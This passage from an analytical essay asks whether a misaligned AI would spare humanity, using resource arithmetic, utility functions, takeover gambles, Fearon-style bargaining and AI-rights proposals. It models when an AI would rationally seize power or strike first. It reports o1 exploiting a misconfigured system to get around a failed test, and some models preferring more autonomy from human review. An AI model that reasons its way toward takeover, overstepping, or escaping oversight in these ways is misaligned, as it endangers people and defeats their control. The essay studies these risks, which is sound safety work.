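
His argument seems right but incomplete, because in his comparison Arnault already has the $77, whereas an AI would first have to take Earth's sunlight. A closer comparison would be $77 lying on the pavement in another city. Arnault would leave it there because the trip would cost him more than $77, not out of kindness.

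Let A be what an AI can get elsewhere, E what it can get from Earth, and C what it uses up in taking it, all in the same units. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to the AI, it compares A + E − C with A. It takes Earth's resources whenever E is greater than C, and A makes no difference. Abundance elsewhere therefore protects humans only if taking what they live on would cost more than it yields. (A would matter to an AI that had less use for each additional unit.)

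Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who expect that an AI would find Earth's resources worth the effort of extracting, estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living things. By these figures, burning every living thing on a piece of land would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An AI might well clear a forest to make room for solar panels, then, but it would have little reason to burn one for fuel.

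### When taking Earth's resources would not pay

People might be protected if taking their land would use more energy than it would yield. Today's solar panels typically produce the energy that went into making them within a year or two, and last for 25 years or more. Removing people and preparing the land would therefore have to use many times as much energy as making the panels before the project stopped producing a net gain. That could be true of steep valleys, small islands and other places that offer little energy for a lot of work. But most people live on flat, sunny land with water nearby, and better machines would reduce the effort needed to use every kind of land. Human resistance would increase that effort, perhaps by a great deal, but then people would be protected by force rather than by needing different resources.

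Because the AI would start out on Earth, distance would offer less protection at first than it would once most of the AI's industry was in space. Lifting a kilogram of material out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, far more than lifting it off a small asteroid. An AI in space might therefore leave Earth's metals where they are, at least while it had asteroids to mine.

Even that is uncertain. Suppose a kilogram of material makes one square metre of solar panel, which turns 20 percent of the sunlight in space into electricity. The panel would generate the minimum energy needed to launch it in about three days. If a real launch used 100 times the minimum, this would take about nine months. Distance would not protect Earth's sunlight, because collectors closer to the Sun could intercept it without anything being launched from Earth.

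A more promising protection is that an AI might delay using Earth. It would have a limited number of machines at any one time and would send them first to wherever they were most productive. Suppose machines in space can double their number every year, while machines on Earth take two years because of clouds, nights and human interference. The AI would then do better to build only in space for as long as there was room to expand there.

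A powerful agent that started with one terawatt of solar power would need about 48 doublings to capture the Sun's entire output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. People would have about 48 years if each doubling took one year, or almost five centuries if each took ten. But once the best places were full, Earth's resources would again be worth taking, and they would be much closer than the next star, which is more than four light years away. So even in this favourable case, abundance elsewhere would only delay the loss.

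The order could also be reversed. Until an AI has factories in space, everything it launches has to come from Earth's mines and power plants. If it built a huge industry on the ground first, the damage to people might come early, and resources from space would arrive too late to help them.

### Harm without competition for the same resource

One species can also exclude another through its waste. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* calls the great oxidation event, about two billion years ago, the most dramatic case of organisms changing their environment. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, released oxygen as waste, and oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it. The descendants of those microbes survive mainly where oxygen doesn't reach, such as deep mud and animals' guts.

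In MacArthur's model, pollution of this kind raises m, the intake the weak species needs to maintain its population. In the first example, the weak species took in 0.35 and needed 0.3. If the strong species' waste raised that need to 0.4, the weak species would die out even though neither species had changed its diet.

An AI's most basic waste is heat, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Adding waste heat equal to 1 percent of that, or about 1,200 terawatts, would eventually warm the planet by roughly 2°C, judging by how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Adding 10 percent would probably make much of the tropics too hot to live in.

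Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of energy, of which data centres use less than 0.06. If their energy use kept growing by 17 percent a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach 1,200 terawatts in about 64 years. The calculation applies to energy from nuclear power or from collectors in space. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the land beneath them would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

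The harm data centres do now is mostly local or comes from burning fuel. Water Foundation reports that heat and contaminants in the water discharged by data centres can damage streams. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2 percent of all emissions from electricity generation. Physics World's *AI data centres electricity use nears country scale levels, finds report* reports that mining for AI hardware uses up water and causes pollution even in regions without data centres.

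An AI's work could cause harm as a side effect whether or not Earth's resources were worth taking. If preventing the harm would use up anything an indifferent AI could put to another purpose, it would do so only when the harm also threatened its own work.

Some conditions that suit people also suit machines. Computers run more efficiently in cool surroundings, and floods and storms damage power lines. But machines can tolerate conditions that people and crops can't. Masanet describes a cooling system that uses liquid at 45°C and works without a refrigeration unit as long as the air outside is no warmer than 40°C. Computers cooled this way could keep running through months of 40°C weather that would ruin most harvests.

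An AI that moved its industry into space would take most of its heat and pollution with it. It might move for its own benefit, because sunlight there is stronger and nearly constant. Space could therefore protect people from the AI's waste for longer than it protected their access to sunlight, provided the AI left before making Earth too hot or polluted for them.

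## Diminishing returns and goals that can be satisfied

An AI that already ran on most of the Sun's energy might have little use for Earth's share. Whether this would protect people depends on what the AI gains from having more. Three features of a goal are easy to confuse:

- Diminishing returns: each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before, but always adds something.
- A ceiling: there is a level of success that the agent can approach or reach but never exceed, however much it owns.
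- A limit in time or scope: the agent cares only about what happens before some deadline or inside some area, such as one factory.

### Why diminishing returns alone spare nothing

The usual example of diminishing returns is logarithmic utility, u(x) = ln x, where x is the fraction of all reachable resources that the agent holds. Each doubling of x adds the same amount, about 0.69. An agent that goes from one billionth of everything to two billionths therefore gains 0.69. An agent that holds everything except the last billionth, and then takes that too, gains

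ln(1) − ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10⁻⁹

This is about 700 million times smaller than 0.69, but it is positive, so an AI with logarithmic utility that held all of the Sun's light except Earth's tiny share would still take that share if it lost nothing by doing so.

An AI with logarithmic utility gains less from extra resources the more it already has, but it always gains something. So it still takes Earth's resources whenever they yield more than it uses up in taking them, just like an AI with linear utility, which values twice the resources twice as much.

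Diminishing returns matter when the AI has to weigh gaining more resources against something else. It might care slightly about people, and that fixed amount of concern could outweigh a small enough gain. Or it might have to risk what it already owns to get more.

### Gambling for everything

Suppose an AI securely holds 10 percent of all resources and could try to seize the rest. It has a probability p of succeeding and getting everything, and otherwise it keeps one millionth.

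An AI with linear utility gambles if

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10⁻⁶ > 0.1

which is true once p passes about 10 percent.

For logarithmic utility, the numbers are simpler with base-10 logarithms, which only rescale the utilities and don't affect the choice. Holding everything is worth 0, holding a tenth is worth −1, and holding a millionth is worth −6. The AI gambles if

p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−6) > −1

so 1 − p has to be less than 1/6, and p has to be more than 5/6, or about 83 percent. Success would multiply the AI's resources by ten, while failure would divide them by ten five times over. It therefore needs odds of better than five to one.

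This protection weakens as the prize grows. Suppose the AI securely holds 2 terawatts, a tenth of the energy humanity now uses, and can gamble it for the Sun's entire output, with one kilowatt left if it fails. Success would multiply its holding by about 10^14.3, and failure would divide it by about 10^9.3. An AI with logarithmic utility would therefore gamble once its chance of success passed 9.3/(9.3 + 14.3), or 39 percent. An AI with linear utility would gamble at almost any odds.

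Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that whether an AI attacks depends on what it expects to get from cooperating, from a successful attack, and from a failed one. If the AI could plausibly but not confidently defeat humanity, an attack is less likely to work, and the AI has less reason to try. Shulman suggested that if people can't make AI robustly safe, they might still build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what the AI expects to get from cooperation and from conquest.

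### Goals with a ceiling

Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so however small the chance of success, a large enough prize would make the gamble worthwhile. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill therefore propose training AI systems towards a different function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α sets how quickly extra dollars lose their value. The AI's utility never exceeds 1, however rich it becomes. With α at 0.01, $394 already gives it a utility of about 0.98.

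Suppose such an AI thinks a takeover has a 50 percent chance of success, and that people would honour a promised payment of x dollars with a probability of only 51 percent. If failing or not being paid leaves it with nothing, it prefers the payment when

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This is true if x is more than 100 ln 51, or about $393. An AI that discounted future income at 10 percent a year would accept a wage of about 10 cents a day. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would have to be about $3.9 million, which people could still afford for a very capable system.

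The AI's seemingly absurd preference for a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe follows from a ceiling on its utility that it reaches very early. Both prizes bring it close to that ceiling, so it picks the likelier one.

A ceiling on utility gives much less protection when the AI is still far below it. The table compares three agents in the takeover gamble. The last has the utility function 1 − 10^(−20x), so a tenth of all resources gives it 99 percent of its maximum utility.

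| Secure share | Share left after failure | Linear agent gambles above | Logarithmic agent gambles above | Agent with a ceiling gambles above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One millionth | 50% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | One millionth | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 98% |
| 0.1% | One millionth | 0.1% | 50% | 4.5% |

In the last row, the agent with a ceiling is more willing to gamble than the logarithmic one because it has only 4.5 percent of what it could want, and so has little to lose.

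A ceiling on utility also doesn't stop an AI from taking resources it can get without giving anything up. With α at 0.01, an AI worth $10,000 is immeasurably close to its ceiling, but another dollar would still increase its utility slightly. An agent that had actually reached its ceiling would be indifferent between taking Earth's resources and leaving them alone.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal fails for an AI that is nearly certain it would win. They hope that people could make deals with less powerful systems and use those systems' work to make later ones safe. But an AI whose power was growing would have a reason to wait until its odds improved. In the original gamble, a logarithmic agent with a 50 percent chance of success would keep its 10 percent, but it would attack once its chance reached 90 percent.

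### Deadlines and narrow goals

In a 2024 framework, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists what must be true of an AI for a takeover attempt to be rational. One condition is that the AI cares about consequences far enough ahead for the takeover to succeed and for it to use the power it gains. For example, a takeover that takes a year would not help an AI that wants coffee within five minutes.

How far ahead is far enough depends on the speed of the takeover. Suppose an AI gets one unit of resources a year by cooperating. A takeover that is certain to succeed would take D years, during which the AI gets nothing, and would bring in ten units a year afterwards. If the AI cares only about the total it has received by year T, it attacks when

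10(T − D) > T

or when T is more than about 1.1 times D. A takeover lasting three years would appeal only to an AI that looked at least three years and four months ahead. If the takeover lasted three weeks, an AI with a horizon of one month would attempt it. Deadlines therefore protect people less as AI becomes faster and stronger.

Carlsmith considers the time horizon of an AI's goals a weak point in the usual case for AI risk. Developers want systems that can complete year-long projects, which is a reason to expect AI to care about the next year but not the next billion. That seems right, although a very capable system might be dangerous even with a one-year horizon. Short-term preferences might also be unstable while a system is in use and give way to longer-term ones, as Alex Mallen warns in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026).

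A goal limited to one place has a similar weakness. Bostrom argued that an AI with such a goal could use distant resources to guard the place it cares about.

### Extra resources as insurance

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that an AI with a limited goal, such as making at least a million paperclips, could still use unlimited resources. After making a million, it could never be completely sure that it had counted correctly, so it would always have a use for more paperclips, better sensors and further checks.

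The objection is sound but limited, because a takeover can only remove whatever doubt the AI has about meeting its goal. If the AI is 99.9 percent sure of meeting its goal by cooperating, a takeover would have to be more than 99.9 percent likely to meet it to be the better choice. Such an AI would have reason to take over for insurance only if it could do so with almost no risk, which would require a decisive advantage. An AI that people threatened to shut down before it finished would be much less sure of meeting its goal by cooperating, and would have more to gain from fighting.

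Tarsney's agent that is happy with nine outcomes out of ten also wants power so that it can rule out the tenth. That motive could be strong if the tenth outcome were likely.

Strong risk aversion can strengthen this motive. An AI with the utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend would go to great lengths to avoid a disaster, and taking over might be one way to do so. They reply that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. In their example, the chance of disaster is 20 percent if the AI cooperates and 10 percent if it rebels. But if it cooperates, it has a 51 percent chance of being paid, and it can use the money to soften the disaster. The chance of a disaster with no relief is then 9.8 percent, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

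That reply works only if money is still useful during the disaster. Thornley and MacAskill also concede that an AI with this attitude to risk whose only goal is human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. They advise developers not to combine that attitude with that goal.

### Satisficers that build maximizers

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that this restraint is unstable because building a maximizer can also be a good enough plan, just as a very lazy person might like to have servants who aren't lazy.

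A satisficer might want at least a 95 percent chance of a million paperclips. It could run an ordinary factory, or it could build a second AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. Both plans meet its standard, and its goal gives it no reason to prefer the factory.

This shows only that a satisficer might build a maximizer. One that considers simple, familiar plans first would probably stop at the factory. But building a maximizer might be impossible to undo. If a satisficer had a 1 percent chance of building one at each major decision, it would have a 63 percent chance of having done so after 100 decisions.

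An agent that maximizes a utility function with a ceiling is more stable. It ranks every plan, and it would give a low rank to creating a successor that gambled with its secure holdings. Thornley and MacAskill add that an agent with their recommended function has no obvious reason to abandon it. Its preferences aren't circular, so nobody could exploit it through repeated trades.

The agent also stays just as cautious when gambles are repeated. With α at 0.01, it values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, and ten independent gambles of this kind at about $380. It therefore has no reason to accept a long series of gambles if it would refuse each one alone. Agents with many other kinds of risk aversion sometimes accept such a series.

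### One open-ended goal among many

Yudkowsky also doubts that training would produce a limited goal. He argues that a goal covering everything the AI knows about is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort. He also thinks that if training left an AI with a hundred haphazard preferences, at least one would probably have no limit. The claim about simplicity is hard to assess. Thornley and MacAskill think a risk-averse paperclip maker would be only slightly more complex than a risk-neutral one, but they say nobody can predict which would be simpler by researchers' formal measures.

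Even if Yudkowsky is right, one open-ended preference need not control the AI's decisions. Suppose the resources an AI already holds securely are enough to fully satisfy its limited goals, which gives it a utility of 1. An open-ended goal adds 0.001 for each multiple of those resources it controls. The AI therefore starts with a utility of 1.001, which a failed takeover would reduce to zero.

- If success would give it ten times its present holding, its utility would rise to 1.01. It gambles only if its chance of success is above 1.001/1.01, or about 99 percent.
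- If success would give it a million times its present holding, its utility would rise to 1,001. It gambles if its chance of success is above 0.1 percent.

A weak open-ended preference therefore has little effect when the prize is modest but dominates the agent's choice when the prize is astronomical. If that preference also had diminishing returns, the threshold would fall much more slowly as the prize grew.

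The first result also depends on the AI having something to lose. Mallen proposes that developers give AI systems whatever they want that is harmless and easy to provide, such as a high score for a finished task, as long as nobody catches them undermining human control. He admits this could backfire. If 90 percent of an AI's motivation were easy to satisfy and 10 percent were ambitious, satisfying the first part would leave the ambitious part to determine most of the AI's decisions. The AI would still be more careful than a purely ambitious one, because it would fear losing the rewards developers give it.

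### Whether developers would keep a contented AI

Yudkowsky writes that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Even if one company were content with an easygoing system, its competitors would not be. He expects training on ever harder problems to produce systems that pursue their goals more relentlessly.

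His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that displayed the text.

The incident is good evidence of persistence but much weaker evidence of unlimited ambition. The model used unexpected means to finish a task, but there is no sign that it pursued anything more once it had the text. Still, a system that tries to get around every obstacle may also try to get around people who stand between it and a limited goal.

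Thornley and MacAskill argue that a contented AI can still work hard, because a utility function describes which gambles an agent accepts, not how hard it works. Most hedge fund traders are cautious with their own money, and their employers design bonuses that make them take more risks with the fund's. Mallen is less confident. He thinks an AI that had most of what it wanted might give up sooner on a difficult task, though further training might correct this. If it didn't, commercial pressure would favour AIs that are harder to satisfy. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that ordinary training may also push AIs towards ambition.

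### How current models handle risk

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models choices between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. When the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, GPT-4.1 valued it at about 7.6 tokens, which is fairly cautious. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which counts as neutral on the researchers' scale. They think newer models are more neutral because they increasingly calculate each option's average payout and choose the higher one.

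The models weren't risk-neutral about large sums of money. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 15 percent of the average to avoid the risk, Claude Sonnet 5 about 24 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8 percent. All four were less cautious at $10. An agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would give up about 13 percent at every scale, since √(0.5 × 1.5) ≈ 0.87. An agent with Thornley and MacAskill's function and α set to 0.01 would give up almost 50 percent at $10 million. The models' preferences therefore seem much closer to diminishing returns than to an early ceiling.

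A test about autonomy is more relevant to takeover. The model chose between a guaranteed share of decisions it could make without human review and a gamble with even odds of getting 80 percent or 10 percent. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 percent over the gamble, and its stated reason was that it didn't value independence for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the gamble to a guaranteed 34 percent because the gamble's average was higher, at 45 percent. They treated autonomy as a quantity to maximize, though this may reflect a habit of doing arithmetic more than any wish for power. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. They also tested only even odds, while a takeover attempt might be very unlikely or almost certain to succeed.

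Developers can partly change these attitudes to risk. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to be cautious in low-stakes gambles. The caution carried over imperfectly to gambles with astronomical stakes.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave like that character. They then presented the choices in unfamiliar forms, for example by hiding them inside a larger task. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on worked examples. For the two Gemma models, the worked examples did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious,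 refusing gambles it should have accepted.

All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. A shorter time horizon might make takeover less attractive, but Dhoot and colleagues did not intend this change. It shows how hard it is to adjust one attitude without changing others.

All of these stakes were hypothetical. Yudkowsky points out that a person who seems to have no wish to rule the universe has never had the chance. A model that turns down a gamble in a test hasn't had the chance either, and nobody can safely test it by offering it a real opportunity to take over the world.

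## The cost of fighting and the room for a bargain

Even an AI that didn't mind risk might leave people something if taking everything meant a fight. Wars use up weapons and fuel and destroy part of what is being fought over. If both sides could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on a similar division beforehand and avoid the losses. The political scientist James Fearon built a model on this observation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and asked why states ever fight.

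### The bargaining range

In Fearon's simplest example, two players can split $100 in any way they both accept. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. A fight is worth an average of $50 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer a split to a fight if the split gives each of them more than $30.

For unequal sides, let everything in dispute be worth 1. The stronger side wins a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_S and c_W. The stronger side can expect p − c_S from fighting and the weaker side 1 − p − c_W. Both prefer peace if the weaker side's share, y, satisfies

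1 − p − c_W < y < 1 − p + c_S

These shares make up the bargaining range. With p at 0.95, c_S at 0.10 and c_W at 0.03, the weaker side can keep between 2 and 15 percent of the prize. The upper limit is three times the weaker side's 5 percent chance of winning, because the stronger side gives up 10 percent of the prize if it fights.

The room for a bargain shrinks as the stronger side becomes surer of a cheap victory:

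| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Most that humans could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 15% |
| 99% | 5% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.11% |

The last column shows the most that people could get, and they might get much less. If the AI can make one final offer, it will offer just enough to stop them from fighting, which is 2 percent in the earlier example. If c_W were 0.10 instead of 0.03, people would do better to accept nothing than to fight.

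Fearon measures costs relative to what a side stands to gain. A war that destroys a million robots is therefore less costly if the AI has a very valuable use for the land it would win. New technology can lower c_S without making war less destructive.

### How decisive fighting is

The model takes p as given. To connect it to the size of the gap between two sides, economists use contest functions, which turn the effort each side puts into fighting into a chance of winning. If F_W and F_S are the two efforts, the weaker side's chance is

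F_W^m / (F_W^m + F_S^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in effort is. It is low where defenders can hide in mountains or behind walls, and high where armies meet in the open and the larger one destroys the smaller.

| Stronger side's advantage in effort | Weaker side's chance, m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 to 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
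| 1,000 to 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The formula can also give each side's share of the prize instead of its chance of winning everything. People would survive with a 9 percent share, but would probably go extinct if they had only a 9 percent chance of winning.

### Why the poorer side may fight harder

In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that the poorer side in a conflict often narrows the gap with the richer one, because it loses less by shifting effort from production to fighting. A side with ten times the resources need not put ten times the effort into fighting.

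In a simple version of his model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Production goes into a common pool, which the sides share according to the contest function. Suppose m is 1 and the sides start with 3 units and 1 unit. The poorer side puts its whole unit into fighting. The richer side also does best to put 1 unit into fighting, since the production it would lose by putting in more would outweigh its larger share. It produces 2 units with the rest, and each side gets 1 unit despite their unequal start.

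The two sides get equal shares of the output as long as the richer one has no more than (2 + m)/m times the resources of the poorer. That limit is 5 when m is 0.5, 3 when m is 1 and 2 when m is 2. Beyond the limit, the richer side gets the larger share, but its advantage grows slowly. When m is 1, a side with a tenth of its rival's resources gets 30 percent of the output, and a side with a hundredth gets 10 percent.

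This is encouraging for people facing an AI that only has more resources, but less so if the AI also fights better. Suppose the two sides have equal resources, m is still 1, and each unit of the AI's fighting effort does as much as 100 units of human effort. The AI then puts 9 percent of its resources into fighting and people put in 91 percent of theirs, but people still get only 9 percent of what is left to share.

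Hirshleifer's model also assumes that neither side can take the other's starting resources or destroy it. Because the richer side can't end the contest, it accepts a stalemate that keeps using up resources. An AI with a decisive advantage could fight once and then put no more resources into fighting.

### Disagreement about who would win

If there is nearly always a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting, wars need another explanation. One is that the two sides disagree about p. In Fearon's $100 example, if each player is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can satisfy both.

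The same can happen between very unequal sides. Suppose an AI correctly estimates that people have a 5 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 10 percent of the prize. The AI would concede up to 15 percent of the prize to avoid the war. If people believe their chance is 30 percent, they will refuse anything below 20 percent, and the two sides will fight a war that people will probably lose.

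Rational opponents could avoid this by showing each other their evidence, but Fearon points out that they often have reasons to hide or distort it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put its chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it.

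The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), expects this problem to be unusually severe between people and AI. Benchmark scores can't be converted into odds of winning a war. Neither side would have earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and many people might dismiss the idea that software could fight them. An AI that had found a vulnerability in military computers could prove its strength by revealing it, but people would then fix the vulnerability.

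A much larger gap in power would remove some of this uncertainty, since there would be little doubt that the AI would win. But the AI would then have little reason to offer much.

Nobody can predict when bargaining will fail, even where failure is possible. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. The model is more useful for showing how much room there is for peace than for forecasting whether peace will last.

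### Prizes that cannot be divided

A bargain can also fail if the sides can't split what they want. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince would sit on the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. He doubts that an indivisible prize often causes war by itself, because states can usually compensate each other, trade one issue for another or even draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts.

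Land, metals and electricity are easy to divide between people and an AI, but the atmosphere is not. People also need a minimum amount of some resources to survive. If they need 5 percent of a resource and the AI would concede at most 2 percent, a bargain is formally possible, but most people would still die under it.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. The threat of later retaliation doesn't deter either of them, because the one who is shot will be dead and unable to retaliate.

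Let p_first be the stronger side's chance of winning if it attacks first, and p_second its chance if the other side does. Peace can last only if

p_first − p_second < c_S + c_W

Suppose an AI would have a 95 percent chance of winning if it struck first, but only a 60 percent chance if people struck first by cutting power to its data centres. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting, the AI needs at least 85 percent of the prize to stay peaceful and people need at least 30 percent. These shares add up to 115 percent, so any division would leave at least one side better off striking first.

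Fearon found little sign that first-strike advantages this large have caused wars between states. Even in July 1914, when European leaders probably exaggerated the benefit of attacking first, they did not reason this way. But an AI system can quickly copy itself to many computers, and people can shut down one that hasn't yet done so. The advantage of moving first could therefore be larger than it was for armies that needed weeks to mobilize.

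The two sides may also find it hard to limit the fighting once it starts. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on focal points, which are obvious places to stop, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These work partly because both sides have cities and civilians they want to protect. An AI might have neither, so it would gain nothing from an agreement to spare each other's cities.

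### Bargains with a side that keeps growing

The commitment problem is probably the most serious obstacle to a bargain between people and AI. The bargain fails because one side can't bind itself to keep it once its power has grown. This can happen even if both sides judge the odds correctly and neither wants a war.

In Fearon's version, two sides divide a resource worth 1 each year, and each values the next year at 95 percent of the current one, so the whole future is worth 20. Suppose an AI has only a 20 percent chance of winning a war today, but a 90 percent chance from next year on. A war would do people as much harm as losing one year's resources.

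- If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15.
- If they wait, the AI can offer them everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year it will demand 95 percent, since people would then rather keep 5 percent than fight. Those later shares are worth 0.95 today, which makes a total of 1.95.

People would gladly accept a permanent half share, worth 10, if fighting now were worth less than that. The AI would gladly promise far more than half to avoid a war that it would probably lose. But it has no way to make a promise that it will still want to keep next year. Fearon's general condition for such a preventive war is

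δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the cost of war to the declining side, and δ is how much that side values next year compared with this one. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.655 and the right-hand side is 0.0025.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will later have to accept, and need not fear a later attack. People would face the same kind of peace if they missed their chance to fight the AI. As the AI's chance of winning rose from 50 to 90 to 99 percent and its cost of war fell from 20 to 5 to 1 percent, the most people could keep would fall from 70 to 15 to 2 percent. The AI could take the rest through a series of peaceful renegotiations.

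A rising side can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own growth. European states that gained territory in the eighteenth century sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. Goldstein similarly suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities, but he points out that this would be hard to negotiate because an agreement about an AI's capabilities changes the balance of power on which it rests. An AI would become weaker by accepting an off switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself.

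The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. When power shifts gradually, the two sides can adjust their bargain a little at a time. Goldstein worries more about sudden jumps, such as when an AI learns to speed up its own development. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* extends the argument to governments, which might attack a rival state before it finishes building a superintelligence.

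### Property and contracts for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal way out. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If it turns out to have unwanted goals, the owner can delete or retrain it, with the support of the police and courts. An AI that cares about its goals therefore has reason to attack first, and people who expect this have reason to do the same.

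They give the two sides these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, although both would be better off with peace.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would not reliably prevent conflict. It transfers value from people to the AI, so people would be tempted to withdraw it. It also works only for some payoffs. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to attacking. If a successful attack is worth 5,000 to humans, they can give up 1,500 and still have 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AI alone. If the attack is worth only 3,999, giving up more than 1,000 leaves them with less than 3,000, so no such right can prevent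 conflict.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, since the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce thousands of ordinary deals, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their example, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, more than either could get by attacking.

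That answers Fearon's gunslinger problem in principle, because the gunslingers no longer gain by shooting. But the arithmetic is more fragile than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting, which makes later gains count for less, and write that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if each deal counts for less than 99.94 percent of the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. With one deal a day, this happens when the AI discounts the future by more than about 20 percent a year. With one deal a week, about 3 percent is enough. If an AI saw a 5 percent chance each year that people would abolish its rights, that alone could make weekly deals worth less than 5,000 to it.

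The comparison also assumes that a winner will never get more than 5,000, while the traders go on earning forever. But an AI that seized the world's factories could keep running them. For the AI to prefer peace, peace would then have to be worth more than what it could produce alone with everything it seized. Whether it is depends on how much the AI gains from trading with people.

Even if trade is valuable enough to make peace possible, both sides may still attack, because each wants to strike first if it expects the other to strike. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AI systems rights early, while they are still easy to control. People would be giving up something real, which might convince later systems that people meant to cooperate.

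An AI could use its wealth to become powerful enough to stop needing the arrangement, so Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional. It might lose them if it improved its own abilities without human oversight, or bought weapons or political influence. People could also make war more damaging to the AI, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced computer chips if it attacked. In the bargaining model, a threat to destroy 10 percent of what the AI wanted would let people keep up to 10 percentage points more. For the threat to work, the system would have to survive the AI's attempts to disable it, and people would have to be willing to use it.

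Salib and Goldstein concede that none of this works for a sufficiently powerful AI. If the first AI systems that people consider for rights are already that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." Their argument is about moderately powerful systems, which they describe as roughly human-level with wide margins on either side. Goldstein makes the same restriction in his work on war, since people who step on anthills don't bargain with ants. One reader of the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* disputed that "human level" covers a wide range. The objection matters because if AI passes through the range in a few months, the law will probably not change in time.

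### Compromise without overwhelming power

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for a more optimistic view in online debates. He says that if AI's power grows gradually, there may be a long period in which no single agent holds nearly all the power. During that period, an AI with its own goals would usually do better by working within the law, because takeover attempts are risky and it could become very rich just by selling its labour. He argues that people who expect a takeover often imagine AI jumping from near helplessness to near omnipotence.

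Barnett adds that human weakness makes an attack easier but also less useful. A billionaire has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker who poses no threat to him. AI systems might also want to preserve property law to protect themselves from other AI systems.

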